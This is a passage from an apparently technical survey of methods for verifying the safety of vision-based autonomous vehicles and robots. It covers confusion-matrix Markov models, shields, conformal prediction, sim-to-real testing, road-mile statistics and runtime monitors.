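The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. If c and e are the probabilities that the aircraft is at the centre and at the edge, then:

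- cₜ₊₁ = 0.95cₜ + 0.9eₜ
- eₜ₊₁ = 0.05cₜ

The remaining probability, 0.1eₜ at each step, is the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway at that step. An aircraft that starts in the centre can leave no earlier than the second step, with probability 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%. The total probability of leaving reaches 8.7% after 20 steps and 62% after 200, although the module is right at least 90% of the time in both states.

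A probabilistic model checker, such as the program PRISM, does this calculation for much larger models and for any requirement in temporal logic.

The same approach works for object detectors. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) use a classifier's confusion matrix to compute the probability that a car meets its safety requirements when there may be a pedestrian on the pavement. They also vary the two figures developers usually publish: recall, the share of real pedestrians the detector finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are real.

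Precision depends on how common pedestrians are. Suppose a detector finds 950 pedestrians in 1,000 images that each contain one, and raises 20 false alarms in 1,000 empty images. Its precision is 98% on this test set, but 32% on a road where only 1% of frames contain a pedestrian. The detection rate of 95% and the false-alarm rate of 2% are the same in both cases, so the Markov chain should use these rates rather than precision. A single confusion matrix also averages over distance, so an engineer analysing a braking car should build separate ones for near and far obstacles.

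### The risk of leaving the taxiway

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues applied the method to TaxiNet with 11,108 images from Boeing. They divided the aircraft's offset into five intervals and its heading into three. The table gives the results for the heading.

| True heading | Images | Estimate "left" | Estimate "straight" | Estimate "right" |
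|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The estimated offset was correct in 62% of images. Multiplying out the published probabilities shows that perception errors make the modelled aircraft turn away in 39% of steps when it is centred and pointing straight. Its chance of leaving the taxiway within the first three moves, the fewest in which it can do so, is 0.9%.

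Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a run-time guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They obtained it by white-box analysis, which found patterns of neuron values that tend to accompany errors above 1 m or 5°. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after a fixed number of consecutive failures (ten in the published model). About 82% of the images passed. Among these, accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for offset. The chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves fell by more than half, from 0.9% to 0.4%, because the aircraft leaves only after several errors, each of which had become less likely.

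The counts come from a finite sample, so the true probabilities may differ. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to compute a confidence interval for the final result from the uncertainty in the counts. PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds for a horizon of 30, but FACT could not analyse beyond the first three moves within two hours. The researchers also had to leave out every error that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never placed a left-pointing aircraft in the "right" interval, but by the 3/n rule an error rate of 0.14% would still be plausible.

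### Separating light from dark

A confusion matrix describes average conditions and can hide dangerous ones. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets. The network classified the heading correctly on 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. They built a Markov chain for each set and computed the highest probability of failure over 40 steps, for an aircraft that starts centred and straight with at least 90% probability.

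| Light in the first and second 20 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random for every step | 30.7% |

The last row pools all the images, as the earlier analysis did. Its result is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. The network is also biased on the dark images. When the aircraft was centred and straight, the network classified it as pointing left 621 times and gave the correct answer only 499 times. This bias makes the aircraft keep steering to the right.

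To use the table, the engineer must know the order of the lighting conditions. Watson and colleagues prove a more general rule for when the order is unknown. It assumes that if the aircraft's likely positions meet some condition at the start of a 20-step stretch, the risk in that stretch is at most ε in any light, and the likely positions still meet the condition at the end if the aircraft has not failed. The risk over k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε at 5%, this bound reaches 40% after ten stretches. The bound is valid but loose, because it assumes the worst light and the worst permitted starting positions in every stretch.

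Separate matrices can also show engineers where to improve a system. In a second case study, a simulated racing car that navigated by LiDAR had a failure probability of 33.8% on four left turns and 6.9% on four right turns.

### Blocking actions that may be unsafe

The same probabilities can help an aircraft on the taxiway. A shield is a program that checks each action the controller proposes and blocks it if it could be unsafe. With perfect perception, this would only require looking up the current state. In Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, the shield has to infer the state from uncertain estimates. It works in three steps:

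1. Before deployment, turn the labelled counts into a confidence interval for the probability of each estimate in each state.
2. While the system runs, keep track of all the beliefs that fit the estimates and actions so far. A belief assigns a probability to each possible true state.
3. Allow an action only if, under every one of these beliefs, the probability that it is safe reaches a chosen threshold.

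For example, suppose the aircraft is left of the centreline with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise right of it. The module returns "left" for 70% to 90% of images taken on the left and for 20% to 40% of those taken on the right. If the next estimate is "left", Bayes' rule gives a new range for the probability that the aircraft is on the left:

- Lowest: 0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54
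- Highest: 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.87

If steering right is safe only on the left side, a shield with a threshold of 0.5 allows it and one with a threshold of 0.6 blocks it. More labelled images would narrow the intervals, so the shield could allow more actions.

Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on a TaxiNet model with 16 states. The table gives the outcomes of 200 runs of 20 steps, with each shield at the threshold that produced the fewest failures. A run is stuck if the shield blocks every action.

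| The shield uses | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest estimate only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| All estimates, with exact probabilities | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| All estimates, with intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

Using intervals instead of exact probabilities reduced failures, but a quarter of runs still failed. A better shield cannot fully make up for such inaccurate perception. The method also requires too much computation to be practical for larger models, including one with 82 states.

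The formal guarantee is weaker than the observed performance. If each allowed action is safe with a probability of at least 0.95, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At that threshold, 66% of the runs avoided failure. Guaranteeing a 99% probability of safety over 20 steps would require a threshold of about 0.9995, and a shield that strict would probably block almost every action.

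### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a bound on the error itself and does not require dividing the states into intervals. The engineer collects n errors on labelled data that the network did not train on, sorts them and takes the one with rank:

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. A new error exceeds this bound with probability at most α. With n = 999 and α = 0.01, the rank is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the bound is the 990th smallest error.

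The proof requires the 999 old errors and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It can exceed the 990th smallest of the old errors only if it is among the ten largest of all 1,000, which has probability 1%. The proof requires no assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution.

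In the braking example, the car could tolerate a distance estimate up to 5 m too long. If the 990th smallest overestimate is 4.6 m, the estimate in a new frame stays within this limit with a probability of at least 99%. But a drive has many frames, and the estimate must stay within the limit in all of them.

### The price of covering a whole drive

The union bound extends the result to several frames, since the probability of at least one violation is no more than the sum of the probabilities for each frame. For 99% confidence across 200 frames, or ten seconds at 20 frames a second, each frame may have a violation probability of at most 0.01/200 = 0.00005.

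The rank formula requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration errors, because with fewer the rank would exceed n. For α = 0.00005, that is 19,999 errors for each step. They should come from 19,999 separate drives, since frames from one drive resemble each other and are not exchangeable with a frame from a new drive. With exactly 19,999 errors, the bound is the largest of them.

The engineer needs far fewer drives if each drive counts as one data point and only its largest error is recorded. If the calibration drives and the new drive are exchangeable, the same formula bounds the largest error in the new drive.

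| What the 99% confidence covers | α for each bound | Minimum number of drives |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 0.01 | 99 |
| Ten seconds, with a bound for each frame | 0.00005 | 19,999 |
| One hour, with a bound for each frame | 0.00000014 | 7,199,999 |
| A whole drive, with one bound | 0.01 | 99 |

The last method needs little data, but its single bound must cover the largest error during the drive. Allowing that error in every state can make the proof fail, as in the traffic-cone example.

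### A separate bound for each region

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by dividing the states into regions. For each region, it takes the largest error from each drive while the vehicle is there, then applies the rank formula. The regions' α values add up to the α for the whole drive. With seven regions and 95% confidence, each region can have an α of 0.05/7, which requires 139 drives. Separate bounds for 90 time steps would require 1,799 drives.

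A search algorithm chooses the boundaries between regions so that the bounds are small where the vehicle spends most of its time and early in the run, because errors made then have the longest to accumulate. The algorithm uses different drives from those used to set the bounds. If it used the same drives, it could fit the regions to their particular errors, and the bounds would be too small for new drives.

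Reachability analysis then assumes that perception can return any estimate within the bound for the current region. If the computed reachable sets avoid the unsafe states, the vehicle is safe with at least the chosen probability. Geng and colleagues tested this at 95% confidence on two systems. The first is Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from blurred images. The second is a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses LiDAR to take a corner. They compared their method with an existing one that adjusts the bound over time instead of by region.

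| | Mountain Car, by region | Mountain Car, by time | Racing car, by region | Racing car, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of reachable sets | 4.36 | 5.51 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Guaranteed distance from walls | – | – | 21.0 cm | 19.8 cm |
| Test drives within the bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours | 213 hours | 196 hours |

*Results for the settings with the smallest reachable sets.*

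The reachable sets shrank by 21% for Mountain Car but by only 0.5% for the racing car. With only two regions, the Mountain Car sets were about twice as large as with seven, and much larger than with the time-based method. But more regions require more computation, because the analysis has to follow a separate branch for each region that a reachable set overlaps.

The racing car's controller always steers fully left or fully right, which produces even more branches. Geng and colleagues merged similar branches to limit their number. With at most 25 branches, the analysis took 49 hours and guaranteed that the car stays at least 9 cm from the walls. With at most 100, it took 109 hours and guaranteed 21 cm.

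The racing car has a probability of at least 95% of taking one five-second corner without touching a wall. That would be a poor guarantee for a passenger vehicle, because under the union bound the 5% risks of 20 such corners add up to 100%, which leaves no guarantee. The real risk may be much lower, but proving it would take more data. A 99.9999% guarantee for one drive needs at least 999,999 calibration drives, even with a single bound.

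The 95% is also an average over all the sets of calibration drives the engineer could have collected. The bounds from any one set may cover slightly less than 95% of new drives, so the test results of 94.2% and 94.6% are consistent with the theory.

### Correlated frames and changing controllers

All these probabilities depend on assumptions about the data. A Markov chain built from a confusion matrix treats errors in successive frames as independent given the state, the same assumption that made Innes and Ramamoorthy's crash estimate unreliable.

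The TaxiNet guard is affected too. In the model, each new image has an independent 18% chance of failing the check, so ten failures in a row would occur about once in 30 million attempts. But if low sun causes the first failure, it will probably cause the next nine. The aircraft would then abort much more often than the model predicts.

Correlation also makes confidence intervals too narrow. If the 11,108 images came from runs of 100 nearly identical frames, they would contain about as much information as 111 independent images, and the correct intervals would be about ten times as wide. Conformal bounds for whole drives avoid this problem because they only require the drives to be exchangeable, so errors within a drive may be correlated in any way.

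However, exchangeability depends on the controller. If an engineer retunes the brakes after calibration, the car will visit different states and spend more or less time in each region. The old drives are then no longer a fair sample of how the car drives, and the engineer has to collect new ones with the retuned brakes. The same happens if a new monitor or shield changes the car's driving.

Probabilities for each true state are less sensitive to this, since the chance of confusing "left" with "right" at a given position does not depend on how the aircraft got there. This is partly why Scarbro and Mangal chose them. But a state in these models is an interval several metres wide, and a new controller could keep the aircraft in a part of the interval where errors are more common. Scarbro and Mangal cite work by Matthew Cleaveland and colleagues that widens the probability ranges to allow for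 such differences.

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shield with one that uses conformal prediction, on simulated taxiing data without any shift. At its safest setting, the conformal shield had fewer failures (12.5%, against 32% for theirs), but more of its runs got stuck (85.5%, against 46%). The conformal shield does not combine successive estimates, so it has less information about where the aircraft is.

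A change in weather or lighting undermines both approaches because it changes the errors. The Mountain Car test covers this only in part. The network was trained on sharp images and tested on blurred ones, but the calibration drives were also blurred. The bounds therefore account for a network that performs badly in known conditions, but they would not hold if the blur appeared only after calibration.

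### Checking the model against new conditions

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address this problem by checking whether a perception model still fits a new environment. Their procedure has three stages:

1. Build a model from data collected in the original environment, with a confidence interval for each probability.
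2. Use a model checker to find the lowest probability of meeting the safety requirement that any values within the intervals allow.
3. Collect labelled data in the new environment and compute how likely it is that the new probabilities also lie within the intervals.

The result is a statement with two probabilities, such as "with 90% confidence, the system meets its requirement in the new environment at least 99% of the time."

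The third stage uses Bayesian statistics. Suppose the module's accuracy in some state can be anywhere between 90% and 96% under the model. In the new environment, the module is correct on 46 of 50 images, or 92%. If every accuracy was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the true accuracy lies between 90% and 96% is now about 53%. With 460 correct out of 500, it would be about 93%. With 30 out of 50, it would be practically zero. Low confidence can therefore mean that the environment has changed or just that there is too little data.

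Peper and colleagues tested the procedure on a simulated agent that had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. In the original conditions, the confidence was between 65% and 78%. They then shifted all the position estimates by a constant amount. For shifts of 2.45 units or more, the agent reached its target in at most 50.5% of runs, and the confidence was zero.

The procedure thus recognised large changes, but smaller ones are harder to recognise. Peper and colleagues left out all shifts between 0 and 2.45 because they could not determine whether the model still covered them. Within that range, the agent's success rate falls from 100% to about 50%. The model's guarantee was also very conservative, at a success rate of only 58% for the original environment, although every test run succeeded.

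For Mountain Car, the guarantee was 99.9%, but the car in the published examples starts on the final slope, at or near top speed. The model for this small problem has about 23,000 transitions, and Peper and colleagues name scalability as the main limitation.

An engineer also has to balance the two probabilities. Wider intervals are more likely to contain the new environment's probabilities, but they allow for worse perception, which lowers the guaranteed level of safety.

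The procedure computes a confidence for each state and then combines these into one value. The theorem covers the most cautious way to combine them, which is to take the lowest. In the experiments, Peper and colleagues used the median instead, because states with little data would otherwise dominate the result. But the median does not reflect how bad the worst states are. If glare ruins perception on a tenth of the taxiway, the median hardly changes, although the aircraft crosses that tenth on every run. A reviewer should therefore ask for the confidence in each state, especially those where a wrong estimate is most dangerous.

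## Checking that results hold outside the simulator

A safety result from a simulator or a fixed dataset applies to a real vehicle only if certain assumptions hold, such as that the real camera's images resemble the rendered ones. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time safety. They found that the papers often describe assumptions about sensing and perception incompletely and rarely state those about neural networks. An engineer who wants to know whether a result transfers may therefore have to write down its assumptions first.

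The most direct way to check simulated results is to run the same scenarios on a real vehicle and compare each pair of outcomes. If a run is unsafe only in simulation, engineers may waste time on a fault the real vehicle doesn't have, while a dangerous fault that appears only in reality can go undetected in every simulated test.

### Simulated failures on a test track

Daniel Fremont, Edward Kim and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They scanned part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, and built a copy of it in a driving simulator. Their car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, which used neural networks to detect obstacles in LiDAR data.

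In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. A Scenic program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of the car's centre, which is 2.1 m behind its front bumper.

Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% were unsafe. The researchers chose seven of these tests to run on the track: two unsafe ones, three marginal ones that were safe but had similar settings to unsafe ones, and two for which all tests with similar settings were safe. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

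| Test | Closest approach, simulation | Closest approach, track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

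Of the eight track runs that repeated an unsafe simulation, five were unsafe (62.5%), and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 that repeated a safe simulation, 14 were safe (93.3%). With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 24% to 91% for the unsafe simulations and from about 68% to almost 100% for the safe ones. Five safe tests are too few to estimate how many failures the simulator misses. One run of a test from the safest group came within 0.3 m of the limit.

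The researchers list several possible causes of disagreement but could not measure how much each contributed. The platform had no suitable automatic trigger, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. GPS errors could shift the car's starting position. The simulated LiDAR returned fewer points than the real one, and Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the laboratory.

To remove the effect of the trigger, they measured the actual timing in several track runs and simulated those runs again, five times each. For four runs with accurate GPS records, they computed the largest deviation between the car's real and simulated paths, counting one second as equal to one metre. This deviation averaged 5.1 to 10.9, compared with 1.1 to 3.7 between repeated simulations of the same run. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did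 not model a slight slope correctly.

If this deviation had a reliable upper limit, a car that stayed safe in simulation by a margin larger than that limit would also be safe on the track. However, the largest margin in the seven tests was 3.45 m, which is less than the smallest measured deviation. Fremont, Kim and colleagues conclude that their simulator is good enough to find useful tests but not to guarantee the real car's safety.

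Perception probably caused only one of the six unsafe track runs. In that run, which ended in the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second. In another, it predicted that the dummy would walk around the car, and in the other four, it alternated between yielding and overtaking. The study is good evidence that failures of a whole driving system can transfer from simulation to the track, but it includes only one probable perception failure, which involved LiDAR rather than a camera.

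Track tests are also slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) aims to learn more from a few hardware runs by fitting a statistical model to them, then using it to look for failures that the simulator does not reproduce. *RADIUM* (2024) includes hardware experiments in which failures predicted in simulation also occurred on real robots.

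### Images, motion and situations

A simulator can differ from reality in how images look, how objects move and which situations occur. Comparing success rates in simulation and reality measures the combined effect of these differences, but each can also be checked separately.

| Difference | Check | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| How images look | Run the network on real and rendered images from the same positions | The estimates differ |
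| How objects move | Give the real and the simulated vehicle the same commands | The paths diverge |
| Which situations occur | Compare road recordings with the scenarios the simulator can generate | Some recordings match no scenario |

Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from robot arms, because trials with them are cheap. Their controllers usually turn images directly into movements, so these studies report how often the robot succeeds rather than the error in an estimate.

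Neural rendering makes simulated images look more like real ones. Gaussian splatting, for example, uses photographs to reconstruct a real scene as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs, which can then be rendered from new viewpoints. *Robot-Aligned 3D Gaussian Splatting for Precise Reaching with Wrist-Camera VLA Policies* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.843 between real video and video rendered along the same camera path. Structural similarity was lower because it is sensitive to small changes in viewpoint and lighting. As with surrogate cameras, the network may still respond differently to real and rendered images that score well. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) therefore tests whether image scores can identify reconstructed scenes in which two policies rank in the wrong order.

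For a braking car, an engineer can compare the network's distance estimates directly. Suppose the network returns 30 m for a rendered image and 34 m for a photograph taken from the same position. Even if the images look alike, the 4 m difference is most of the 5 m overestimate that the car could tolerate in the earlier example.

*Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) separately tests how a new gripper's appearance and physics affect policies controlling a simulated robot arm. Two policies succeeded in 0 and 2 of 100 attempts when only the appearance changed, and in 43 and 35 when only the physics changed. The change in appearance therefore did more harm, but painting new grippers in the old one's colours did not help.

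Testing in a second simulator can show, before any track tests, that results may not hold outside the first. In *ROBOGATE* (2026), seven policies failed completely in a new simulator, even with standard lighting and centred objects, although such models do well on academic benchmarks. The paper attributes the failures partly to differences in rendering.

Differences in motion can be just as damaging. In *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026), a robot that turns a cube succeeded in 99.2% of simulated attempts but in only 19 of 25 real ones (76%). The real cube turned too far or not far enough, so the robot needed three times as many steps on average. Making the simulator's images more realistic would not have corrected this difference in motion.

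*SO-101 Bench* (2026) paired real and simulated runs, and their outcomes matched in 56% to 91% of cases, depending on the policy. In 57 of the 67 mismatches, the robot succeeded only in simulation, partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and so easier to knock out of place. The paper treats simulated success rates as an upper limit on real ones, but finds that comparisons between policies in simulation also hold on the real robot. In three of the four mismatches on the test track, the failure occurred only in simulation, probably because the researchers had deliberately chosen so many simulated failures to repeat there.

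The overall difference can also be small. The policies in *Morphometric Imitation* (2026) grasped objects successfully in 89.3% of 300 real trials, 4.4 percentage points below their simulated rate. But the robot did much worse than in simulation with a ring-shaped object and much better with a cube, and these larger differences partly cancel out in the average.

Differences between simulated and real situations are the hardest to check, because a simulator contains only what someone puts into it. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) placed mirrors near a robot arm and ran 40 real-world trials per policy in each condition.

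| Policy | No mirror | Upright mirror | Mirrored tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77.5% | 52.5% | 27.5% |
| FastWAM | 60% | 30% | 10% |

*Share of real trials that succeeded.*

Success had also fallen in simulation, so this failure transferred to the real robot. However, the researchers found it in simulation only because they had thought of adding a mirror. Recordings from ordinary operation can reveal situations that nobody thought of. An engineer can sample these recordings at random and check whether the scenario program could have produced each one.

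### Simulators learned from video

A video world model is a network that predicts the camera images that follow a robot's actions. It can learn from recordings of the real robot, so it may reproduce appearance and motion more closely than a hand-built simulator.

*WEVO* (2026) used both kinds of simulator to improve a policy for three tasks, then tested the results in 20 real trials per task. The original policy succeeded in 40%, 20% and 10% of trials. More training in the conventional simulator reduced these rates to 30%, 0% and 0%, while the best method that used the world model raised them to 85%, 75% and 65%. Training directly on the real robot's data gave 60%, 45% and 40%.

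This makes the world model a good place to train, but a safety test also needs it to predict failures correctly. *WorldFailBench* (2026) examines this requirement. A world model can match the robot's success rate and still predict the wrong failures, for example if the robot fails only in glare and the model predicts just as many failures only in fog. A reviewer should therefore ask for a comparison of individual runs.

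### What road miles can show

Driving on public roads exposes a vehicle to real images, motion and situations together. The difficulty is that serious crashes are rare. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that it is no more deadly than human drivers, who had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. If the fleet has no fatal crash, the 3/n rule gives the answer at 95% confidence:

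3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

By the same reasoning, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers has only about a 22% chance of passing the test by covering 275 million miles without a death.

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has the largest published record of driverless miles. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares the number of crashes involving these cars, regardless of fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

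| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | −93% |

*Number of crashes, the first three rows calculated from Waymo's published differences.*

This is enough driving to support a strong claim about serious crashes. Even allowing for chance, three crashes instead of 58 imply a rate at least 85% lower, if the human figure is right. That figure is an estimate, because police records leave out many human crashes. Waymo corrects for this in the row for any injury but not in the rows for serious injuries and airbags, so its advantage in those rows is probably larger than it looks.

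Waymo's record does not yet support a claim about deaths alone. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and even with no deaths, its mileage would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed. Results for single cities can also be weak evidence. Over the 8.6 million miles Waymo drove in Atlanta, human drivers would be expected to have only 1.9 serious crashes, and would have none about 15% of the time. Waymo had none there, which appears as a 100% reduction but could be due to chance.

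*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found fewer crashes, with 68% fewer of the kind that people usually report to the police. According to Collision Repair Mag, this figure is based on 64 crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the comparison covered only about 555,000 miles. At the average human rate, a driver would have two or three crashes over that distance.

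These results apply to one fleet on the roads it used. IIHS excluded motorways because Waymo did not drive on them during the study period, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results do not transfer to another company's cars or to snow. They also describe the whole vehicle, so they do not show how accurate its camera network is. A fleet with a low crash rate can still have specific faults, and CBT News mentions several recent Waymo recalls.

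### When the software changes

Waymo reports driving over 4 million miles a week. At 4 million, it takes more than 15 months to cover 275 million miles, and the software is likely to change many times in that period. The total then combines miles driven by different versions of the software, and the latest version may be better or worse than the average.

Suppose a company releases a new version every two months, so that each version covers about 35 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 8.6 deaths per 100 million miles, about eight times the human rate. Less serious crashes are more frequent, so they can be used to detect a change sooner. At the rates in Waymo's record, the new version would have about 23 injury crashes, compared with about 130 if it were as dangerous as human drivers. A general decline in safety would therefore show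 within weeks, but a new fault that affects only orange vehicles, for example, could remain hidden much longer.

Recorded drives can help to compare a new version of the perception module with the previous one. The engineer runs the old images through the new version and looks for estimates that have become worse. This check does not replace closed-loop tests.

Recordings can supply some of the ground truth. Suppose a car estimates that a parked vehicle is 40 m ahead, then travels 30 m and accurately measures the remaining distance as 14 m. The true distance was 44 m, so the first estimate was 4 m too short. The engineer can collect such errors without a test track, but this method alone will not find obstacles that the car never detected.

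### Monitors for the operational design domain

Even a well-tested system can meet conditions its tests did not cover. A run-time monitor checks for signs that the vehicle has left its operational design domain and triggers a safe response, such as slowing down. Mitra and colleagues point out that the true state is unknown on the road, so the monitor has to use indirect signs.

| What the monitor observes | Example of an alarm | What it can miss |
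|---|---|---|
| Weather and light | Fog is thicker than in any test | Conditions that nobody listed, such as mirrors |
| The network's internal values | Values differ from those on familiar images | Unfamiliar scenes that produce familiar values |
| The sequence of estimates | A parked car seems to jump from 30 m to 45 m away | An error that stays constant |
| Errors in predicted images | The next image differs from the prediction | An obstacle that is hard to see in every image |

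World models are useful for the last kind of monitor. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses one to detect failures of two-armed robots. The monitor raises an alarm when the world model's predictions become very uncertain, so nobody has to list the possible failures in advance. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), a safety filter measures how wrong its world model's recent predictions were and becomes more cautious as the errors grow. In a published example, it intervened earlier than other filters and prevented a failure.

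Every monitor makes mistakes. The guard that Păsăreanu and colleagues added to TaxiNet accepted about 82% of images, and the heading was correct for 76% of those, compared with 70% of all images. These figures imply that, of every 100 images, the guard rejected about 10 with a wrong heading and 8 with a correct one, and accepted 20 with a wrong heading. It therefore missed two thirds of the errors, and almost half of its rejections were false alarms. Some of the errors it missed may have been small, since it was designed to detect large ones.

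False alarms become a serious problem when failures are rare. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well general-purpose vision-language models judge whether a robot succeeded, using 2,197 real attempts. The models' average balanced accuracy was 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. If a model judged 77% of successes and 77% of failures correctly, and 1 attempt in 100 failed, then in 1,000 attempts it would detect about 8 of the 10 failures and raise about 228 false alarms.

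The same problem arises with a car's monitor, at a higher speed. If the monitor checks 20 images a second and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them, that makes 72 false alarms an hour. The engineer could require five alarms in a row before the car reacts, which would remove most isolated ones. But at 20 m/s, the car travels another 4 m between the first alarm and the fifth, and the safety argument has to account for that distance.

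Better detection cannot remove every hazard, because a monitor can only check a limited time ahead. *WAtcher* (2026) checks short sequences of a robot's planned actions before the robot carries them out. The researchers simulated a perfect detector that rejected every sequence in which a hazard occurred. Some hazards remained because they began after an accepted sequence had ended, for example when an object tipped over after the robot had put it down.

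A monitor is still a valuable addition to a proof because it can detect when the proof's assumptions fail. Suppose a proof assumes clear weather, 1 drive in 100 runs into fog, and the monitor detects the fog in 90% of these cases. The monitor then reduces the share of drives that continue outside the proof's assumptions without warning from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. To justify the 90% figure, the engineer needs recordings from outside the design domain, where data are usually scarcest. The response to an alarm must also work when perception fails. For example, a car that stops because of fog may not have a reliable estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead.

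## Choosing methods and assembling a safety case

An engineer who has to show that a camera-guided vehicle is safe will usually need several methods, because each leaves gaps that another can fill. The engineer can narrow the choice with five questions, whose order matters because an early answer can rule out a method before anyone spends months on it.

### Are the weights available?

White-box tools need the network file and a formal specification of the property. The competition that Ladner and colleagues organise has a standard format for each. A carmaker that buys its camera system as a sealed unit doesn't have the file, so it can only use black-box methods unless the supplier runs the proofs. It can still write a perception contract into the purchase requirements, so that both companies can test against it without the supplier having to reveal its network.

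Mitra and colleagues consider most realistic, state-of-the-art networks too large for formal verification, so a team may choose not to analyse a network even when it has the weights. A proof is worth attempting if few inputs vary and someone can write down a property that matters for the vehicle's behaviour. Otherwise, the team can still use the weights to build a run-time guard from the network's internal values, like the one for TaxiNet.

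### Does perception output a few numbers?

Some vehicles use an end-to-end network, which turns camera images directly into steering and braking commands. Such a network doesn't output a distance estimate to compare with the ground truth. Perception contracts, surrogate perception models and confusion matrices all depend on that comparison.

Other methods still work on an end-to-end network N. With a surrogate camera g, one step of the loop becomes sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, N(g(sₜ, zₜ))), and an engineer can try to prove the loop safe in the usual way. Falsification also works, because it only needs the vehicle's path. O'Kelly and colleagues estimated failure rates for such a network.

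An engineer can also write a contract for commands instead of estimates. The braking car from the earlier calculation must brake fully once it is within 41 m of the obstacle, so the engineer tests whether the network commands full braking on labelled images from that range. If it fails, the engineer has no braking threshold to raise and has to retrain the network or add a separate braking system. A separate system with its own distance estimate can override the network, and the contract then applies to that estimate. However, glare can cause errors in both if they share a camera.

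Adding a distance output to an end-to-end network is of limited help because the output may be accurate even if the braking command doesn't depend on it.

The main argument for end-to-end networks is that they can use details that a short list of numbers leaves out. But engineers can find the cause of a failure more easily with a separate perception module. For example, they can replace the module's estimates with the ground truth, as Fremont and colleagues did for TaxiNet. This requires an interface between perception and control, which end-to-end networks lack.

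### How many state variables matter?

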